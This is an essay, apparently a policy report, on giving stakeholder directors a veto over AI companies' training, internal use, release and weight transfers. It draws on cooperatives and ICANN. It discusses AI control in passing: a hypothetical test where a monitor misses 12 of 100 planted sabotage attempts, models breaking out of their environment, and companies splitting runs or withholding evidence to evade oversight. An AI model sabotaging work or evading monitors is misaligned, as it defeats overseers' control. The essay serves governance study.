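A government could appoint a director immediately. But the American government answers to only about 4% of the world's population, and it has its own political and military reasons to favour or oppose the release of an AI model. Several governments could share a seat, but they would have to agree on a candidate.

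### Cooperatives with several kinds of member

Some cooperatives already divide power among groups with different interests. France created the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif* (SCIC), or collective-interest cooperative, in 2001. Each SCIC must have at least three kinds of member, including people who work for it and people who use its goods or services. The third might be a local council, volunteers or investors.

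Each member of a SCIC has one vote by default, but the SCIC can sort its members into three or more voting colleges and give each college between 10% and 50% of the total vote, regardless of how many members it has. These weights cannot depend on how much money members have invested. A college with exactly half the vote can block an ordinary resolution but cannot pass one alone.

Suppose an AI company used this system for a proposal to delay a product, and counted votes proportionally within each college:

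| College | Weight | Support within the college | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Users | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Creators | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Public bodies | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

The proposal passes even though nine in ten users oppose it and users may outnumber everyone else by thousands to one. The weights determine the result, so the founders who set them have great power over later disputes. If the founders had given users 50%, employees 20% and public bodies 10%, and left creators at 20%, the same opinions would have produced only 43% in favour.

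A SCIC must also put at least 57.5% of its annual profit into reserves that its members can never share out. This would put off most of the investors who pay for data centres, so an AI company is more likely to copy the SCIC's voting colleges than the whole legal form.

Eroski, a supermarket cooperative from the Basque Country in Spain, has just two groups, workers and consumers. Each sends half the delegates to the general assembly and holds half of the twelve seats on the governing council. A majority is seven votes, so either group can block a proposal with its six, unless the chair has a casting vote, as in Germany.

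Eroski's balance depends on who counts as a member. When it expanded across Spain, many of its new staff worked for subsidiaries and did not belong to the cooperative, so the worker half did not represent them. An AI company could similarly reduce the number of employees eligible to vote for directors by moving work to contractors.

### ICANN's user election

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Its decisions can affect everyone online, so it has faced much the same problem as an AI company that wants to represent humanity.

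In October 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors, one from each region of the world. It reported that about 158,000 people registered online, 76,000 became eligible and 34,035 voted. Voters had to wait for a PIN to arrive by post. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, an unknown number of people could not register because they could not reach the server, and the voting system broke down twice. The center's observers still thought the election gave the board greater legitimacy.

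American critics complained that a few hundred voters in Africa had chosen as many ICANN directors as voters in North America had, according to Caslon Analytics' *ICANN profile*. The *Interim Report* (2001) from NAIS, a group of academics and non-profits, found "deep confusion" about whom ICANN was meant to represent.

In June 2002 ICANN's board approved a restructuring despite complaints that it left the public out (Wagner 2002, *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*). ICANN ended the user-elected seats later that year. CircleID's *A Closed And Secret Process Is Not The Answer To Reform* conceded that the user-elected directors had no means of representing users, but said they had tried to open ICANN's workings to public view. The board could abolish their seats, and any stakeholder seat without its own protection faces the same danger.

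### ICANN's present thresholds

Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, a nominating committee now fills eight of the sixteen voting seats on the board. The three organisations for internet addresses, country domains such as .fr, and generic domains such as .com each nominate two directors. The user community nominates one, and ICANN's president holds the remaining seat. Serving government officials cannot be directors.

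A separate association, the Empowered Community, formally appoints every ICANN director except the president and can take ICANN to court. Its five members are the three industry-based organisations, a committee for users and a committee of governments. The thresholds below come from the bylaws and from *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, BTW Media's analysis of how the system has worked.

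| Power | Bodies needed to get a petition to a public forum | Final support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | None, the board proposes it | 3 of 5 |
| Remove a nominating committee director | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Remove a director nominated by one of the other bodies | That body alone | Three-quarters within that body |
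| Remove the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 of 5 |

Any two of the five bodies can also block any joint decision by objecting to it. The CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2015), a working draft of the system, explained that no single group should be able to use a power alone or stop the others from using it.

The Empowered Community has used its power to approve changes. In July 2026, four of its five bodies accepted amendments on how ICANN's work is reviewed, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). The fifth, the governments' committee, abstained. The amendments were uncontroversial, and the board's chair had predicted at a public forum that the process would be "straightforward" (ICANN (2026)).

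The users' committee has been less successful when opposing the board. In 2025 it challenged the postponement of a review of ICANN's accountability. The Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025) records that no other body supported the petition in time. BTW Media reports that the country-domain organisation shared the concern about delays but wanted to rethink the reviews before starting another.

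The committee tried again in June 2026, when it asked the others to reject a bylaw change that would let ICANN put off such reviews for longer. It claimed to represent the interests of more than six billion internet users (ALAC, *Rejection Action Petition Notice*, 2026). The address organisation consulted its regional registries and received no input in favour of the petition (ASO, 2026). The petition lapsed after a week without a second supporter (Wheeler, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, 2026). Nobody petitioned against that year's budgets. The Empowered Community appears never to have rejected a budget or removed a director.

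That record could mean the board avoids decisions that would provoke a revolt. BTW Media thinks the thresholds protect ICANN from capture by one group but also favour decisions the board has already made. The failed petitions suggest that users can seldom stop an ordinary decision when they need support from industry bodies with other priorities. The process is also slow. A contested rejection can take ten weeks, with 21 days for petitions, 7 to find a supporter, 21 for a forum and 21 for the final decision.

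### Five ways to choose

| Method | Example | Who has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Election | ICANN in 2000 | People who are easy to reach and motivated to vote |
| Nomination by recognised bodies | ICANN today | Groups that are already organised |
| Appointment by a public authority | Fannie Mae before 2008 | The government of the day and its allies |
| Random selection of citizens | Belgium's permanent citizens' council | Whoever briefs the citizens and sets their options |
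| Self-renewing trustees | Anthropic's trust | People the present trustees know and respect |

Election works best for employees, because it is clear who can vote and the voters can judge the candidates. Creators and displaced workers would probably have to rely on nominating bodies. Trustees who choose their own successors can resist investors but, like those at Reuters, do not answer to the people they are supposed to protect.

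Of these methods, only random selection gives people who belong to no organisation the same chance of being chosen as everyone else. It works poorly for filling a few board seats directly. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, four directors drawn at random have a 66% chance of including none of its members (0.9⁴). For a panel of 100, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Such a panel could interview candidates and choose the directors. Its members would then not need to read accounts or take on directors' legal duties. Because people can decline to serve, organisers would still have to correct for groups that refuse more often.

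### Proposals for AI companies

After OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Altman, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for members of the public to sit on AI companies' boards. In remarks quoted in The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies*, he said an inclusive group of directors could see what was going on and "act in a way different from the regulators". The quoted remarks do not specify who would choose these directors. Christopher Stone had made a similar case for public directors in 1975.

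*Shared Code* makes a more specific proposal for a stakeholder council, with a changing membership of experts and members of the public, that could hold a seat on the company's board. The council could also work under a contract, as the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions does. The council's decisions "may or may not be binding". One seat on a board of twelve would give the council information and a say in discussions, but no power to block anything. Ben & Jerry's experience shows how fragile a contract can be. The paper also suggests that an outside organisation could hold a golden share, which would give it a real veto to use against specific violations of the mission.

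In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public power without a board seat. A representative panel of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow, from drafts submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. Some federal contracts would require a model trained on one of the three, but a company willing to forgo those contracts could ignore the constitutions.

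Frazier's panel would decide how a model should behave, not whether it is safe to release. Government and industry experts would write the panel's training materials, and a federal agency would assess the drafts, so the experts and the agency could influence the result without voting. Still, unlike Facebook's voters, the panel would have a clear choice, and its decision would have a consequence.

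### Legitimacy, expertise and capture

Critics can fairly ask what entitles a handful of people to speak for the public. ICANN's users' committee speaks for six billion people, very few of whom have heard of it. One reply is that stakeholder directors should not claim such a mandate. ICANN's bylaws require directors to serve as individuals, not as representatives of the bodies that nominated them, and Delaware law is similar. Stakeholder selection would then matter because it brings in people who know and care about different things. Directors elected only by shareholders have no better claim to speak for outsiders. BTW Media suggests that nominating bodies publish whom they consulted and how many replied, which would at least show when a mandate is weak.

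A more practical worry is that members of the public would lack expertise. The Corporate Governance Institute, which sells training to directors, predicts that adding them to an expert board would be disruptive and that other directors might find them a nuisance at first. A randomly chosen citizen probably could not tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was sound. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable in exchange for a useful product, because that is not a technical question. *Shared Code* proposes that juries of experts score the severity of test results, and a public panel could use those scores when deciding what the company should do. This division works only if the experts do not depend on the company for their income.

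The company could also capture the groups that choose the directors. It might give grants to a union's training programme, license a publisher's archive or hire a safety institute to test its models, and their nominees might then be less willing to oppose it. Having several nominating bodies makes capture harder, though ICANN's users found that it also makes opposition harder to organise. An AI company could easily copy ICANN's rule that the governments' committee cannot vote on a challenge to a board decision that was based on the committee's formal advice. Under a similar rule, an institute that had approved a model's safety tests could not vote when other stakeholders challenged the model's release.

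## Which decisions an AI company could reserve, and how a veto would run

The charter has to say which decisions stakeholder directors can block. A workable clause names an event that a computer log, a contract or the share register will record, and says who must report it. A clause covering "anything dangerous" would leave managers to decide when they need consent.

### Eight decisions to reserve

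| Decision | Possible trigger | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a very large training run | The run would use at least half as much computing power as the company's largest so far, or the company forecasts a model more capable than any the board has approved | Head of computing |
| Using a model internally | Anyone outside the team testing it gets access, or it can run code on company systems | Head of security, from access logs |
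| Releasing a model | Anyone outside the company except contracted testers gets access, or an existing release reaches a new group or loses a restriction | Head of product |
| Weakening the safety policy | A draft removes a commitment, raises a danger threshold or grants an exception | General counsel |
| Transferring model weights | A copy leaves an approved list of machines | Head of security, from an automatic alert |
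| Taking military work | The company is about to sign, renew or loosen a contract with a defence or intelligence agency, directly or through a reseller | General counsel |
| Change of control | Someone offers to buy the company or its main assets, or a new holder passes 15% of the votes | Company secretary |
| Abolishing the veto | A proposal would change the charter, the board's size or voting rules, or the budget of the directors' technical staff | Company secretary |

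Training runs are the hardest to define. A fixed limit on computing power is easy to check but soon goes out of date. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

OpenAI has proposed common limits based mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but also a lower score,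 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

The trigger in the table should count reinforcement learning as part of the run. The company makes the capability forecast itself, so its computing records matter more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, including the chip-hours used and details such as the model and data involved.

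"Release" needs a definition too, because companies now release models in stages. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited outside group in April 2026 and had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. If only general availability counted as a release, Mythos could have reached its first outside users without a vote.

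A company may have more than one safety policy. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and keeps another of its own. The veto should cover both, or the company could loosen whichever the charter left out.

Transfers of model weights need the strictest rule because nobody can take back a copy. Military contracts may be secret, so at least one stakeholder director would need a security clearance, like those held by the outside directors of foreign-owned defence contractors.

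Control of a company can change without a board decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its business partners' non-voting shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. A company cannot stop investors from trading its shares on an exchange, but its charter could withhold a new holder's votes above 15% until the board consents.

### Why a veto over release is not enough

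*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

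If stakeholder directors could veto only releases, a company could use a model internally without their consent. Internal use could still do a great deal of harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Such a veto might even encourage a company to keep its most dangerous models in-house, where fewer outsiders could examine them.

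Anthropic disclosed one such model in August 2026, called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. If each one needed seven votes, voting would take up most of the directors' time. The trigger for internal use should therefore exempt a version that has no additional permissions and is no more capable than the best model the board has approved. The directors could also track how much of the company's research is done by AI, one of three quantities that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track.

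*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation that would also cover what companies do internally. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and when it starts using one internally, and would let the authorities stop either activity. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

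### Ethics boards, independent agencies and Meta's Oversight Board

Technology companies have tried several kinds of AI ethics board, most of which only give advice. Google closed an external council in 2019, a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, kept its board for three years. In 2022 nine of the eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them.

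An ethics board of employees learns more about the company, but managers can dismiss its members or close it. An outside board is more independent but relies on the information the company sends it. A company could combine the two by giving outside directors the votes and their own technical staff inside the company.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests protecting such staff in the way the Federal Reserve is protected. The president cannot dismiss the Federal Reserve's leaders at will, and it does not depend on Congress for its money. Caputo notes that OpenAI's board needed information to check the chief executive but relied for it on safety groups he had chosen. He proposes that the board ratify appointments to these groups, that their members be protected from dismissal, and that a separate fund pay for their work. He accepts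 that this would slow the company down.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts. Meta pays for it through a trust funded several years in advance. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, advise AI companies to give overseers irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and a duty to publish their reasons.

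The Oversight Board's record is weaker evidence of whether a company would obey a veto over an AI model. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, but holding back a model could cost billions of dollars. The board's policy recommendations are a closer comparison, because changing a policy can be expensive, and Meta is free to reject them.

### One decision from notice to outcome

Suppose a board has nine members, three of them stakeholder directors, and reserved decisions need seven votes. The other six directors cannot reach seven on their own, so the three stakeholder directors can block a proposal if they all vote against it. The company has just trained a model and wants 400 researchers to use it to help build the next one.

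| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The head of security notifies all nine directors and supplies the evidence |
| 3 | The directors' technical staff confirm that the evidence is complete or list what is missing |
| 14 | The technical staff report to the whole board |
| 21 | The board votes |
| 28 | Deadline for directors who refused consent to give written reasons |
| 81 | A refusal expires, and the company can ask again without new evidence |

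**Evidence.** The company supplies every test result, including those from abandoned tests, along with a list of the systems the model could reach, a record of incidents and any objections from its safety staff. It must put the worst results in a short summary, because readers can miss them in a long report. Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

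**Technical staff.** Six specialists work for the stakeholder directors, who choose the head of the team. The company pays five years of the team's budget into a trust in advance, and dismissing a specialist takes seven votes. The specialists can rerun tests on the company's machines and interview employees in private.

In this case they plant 100 attempts at sabotage in the model's work, and the company's monitoring system misses 12. On day 21, six directors vote for the proposal and three vote against, so it fails by one vote.

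The three directors must give written reasons that describe the danger, cite the evidence and say what would change their minds. They ask for a monitor that catches at least 98 of 100 attempts, and for the model to have no access to the code that grades it. The company publishes their reasons after removing trade secrets, and says how much it removed.

The company improves the monitor and asks for approval again on day 56. The second review takes ten days because the staff need to check only what has changed. The monitor now catches 99 attempts, and the board approves the model by eight votes to one on day 66. The delay is within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would require of every frontier company. If the model had passed the first time, the wait would have been three weeks.

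If none of the three directors has given written reasons by day 28, the proposal needs only an ordinary majority of five votes. Without this deadline, they could block a proposal indefinitely by staying away or abstaining. The count of days pauses while evidence is missing, so the company cannot gain by withholding it.

In an emergency, the chief executive and one stakeholder director can together approve a step for 14 days, but only if the company can reverse it. During a large cyberattack, for example, they could give the people defending a hospital network access to an unreleased model. They could never hand over the model's weights, because the company could not undo that.

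The directors also need a way to stop something already under way. Any of them can call a board meeting within 24 hours, and each approval lapses if the model breaks out of its permitted environment or crashes a company system. Under a condition like this, OpenAI would have needed seven votes to resume its evaluations after the server crash in July 2026.

If the stakeholder directors refuse the same proposal twice, holders of three-quarters of the shares can override the veto, but only if a panel of three outside experts agrees that the company has met the directors' conditions or that nobody could meet them. The board and the body that appoints the stakeholder directors choose the panel together, before any dispute. German shareholders can override a supervisory board without such a panel, but at an AI company that would leave the decision to the people who stand to profit from it. Abolishing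 the veto itself would require the appointing body's consent, which shareholders could not override.

### Ways around the veto

If one of the three stakeholder directors is absent, the veto may fail, depending on how the voting rule is worded. "Three-quarters of the directors present" means seven votes at a full meeting but only six when eight directors attend, so the six other directors can pass the proposal without any stakeholder support. If the charter instead requires seven votes regardless of attendance, they are still one short. A fixed number also protects the veto during a vacancy, which a company could otherwise prolong by refusing to seat a new director, as Magnum allegedly did at Ben & Jerry's.

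Capture does more damage than absence, because a captured director supplies the seventh vote. If each stakeholder director independently has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, all three resist in only 73% of cases (0.9³). If reserved decisions needed eight votes, two directors could block them, and the chance that at least two of the three resist is about 97%. But any two directors, including two executives, could then block a reserved decision too. No voting rule would help if the company captured the body that appoints all three. Banning directors from working for the company for several years after they leave the board would remove one obvious inducement.

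Withheld information is harder to detect. The charter could void any approval if the company had left out evidence, and let employees send documents to the technical staff without a manager's permission. But voiding an approval would not undo what the model had already done, so the staff also need their own access to the company's systems, which companies are reluctant to give. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz reports that they have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

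A company can also split a decision into parts that each stay below the trigger. If the trigger for a training run is 50 million chip-hours, the company could run three jobs of 20 million each, for a total of 60 million, with each job continuing from the model the last one produced. The charter should require adding up all the chip-hours that go into one model over, say, a year. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. With an error that large, a reported 48 million chip-hours could really be about 51 million, so the technical staff should examine any reported total above 47 million.

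Relabelling work has a similar effect. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts research on safety and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as such research. The technical staff could make that decision instead.

### Delay while rivals proceed

Managers are likely to object most strongly to the delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing the training and testing of its strongest models, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026.

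A refusal may also just pass the work to a competitor. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told colleagues and the public that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

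But the companies already accept delays longer than the three weeks in the example. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In August OpenAI slowed its release of Astra, while Anthropic said it needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Despite OpenAI's slower release, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, but it suggests that a delay of a few weeks need not ruin a company.

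Competition is a weaker argument against vetoes over internal use and weights than against a veto over release. If a model could help criminals attack power stations, holding it back achieves little once a rival releases one just as capable. But if the danger is that the model will break out of the company's own tests, or that a thief will steal its weights, stopping the model prevents that harm whatever rivals do.

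Common rules would reduce the disadvantage, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want them, but their proposals differ on enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one. American rules would still not bind Chinese laboratories. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, which no single company's directors could provide.

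### Secrecy, deadlock, blame and the cost of capital

Directors can read confidential evidence without publishing it, though companies will worry about leaks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material, so readers knew they had to take more on trust.

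Deadlock would usually leave things as they were. If the directors blocked a release, the company could keep selling its older models. Deadlock is more dangerous when the existing situation is unsafe, so the list of reserved decisions includes weakening the safety policy but not strengthening it.

Stakeholder directors might also refuse too often, because everyone would know about a disaster caused by a model they approved but might never learn that a model they blocked would have helped find a cure. Technical staff and written conditions should make a refusal out of fear harder to defend, though they will not remove the temptation. Executives could also misuse an approval by blaming the stakeholder directors for a release that the executives themselves had wanted.

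Investors may pay less for shares in a company if somebody else can block its most profitable product. Before Anthropic's listing, media reports put its possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, even though public shareholders would have little control. This is only weak evidence that investors would tolerate a veto, since Anthropic's trust does not have one. If a veto lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by 2%, shareholders would lose $30 billion.

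Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, so a veto that prevented one would protect shareholders too. Investors may mind unpredictability more than the veto itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, supports clear regulation but told Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A charter that fixed the veto's triggers and deadlines before investors bought their shares would at least let them price the risk.
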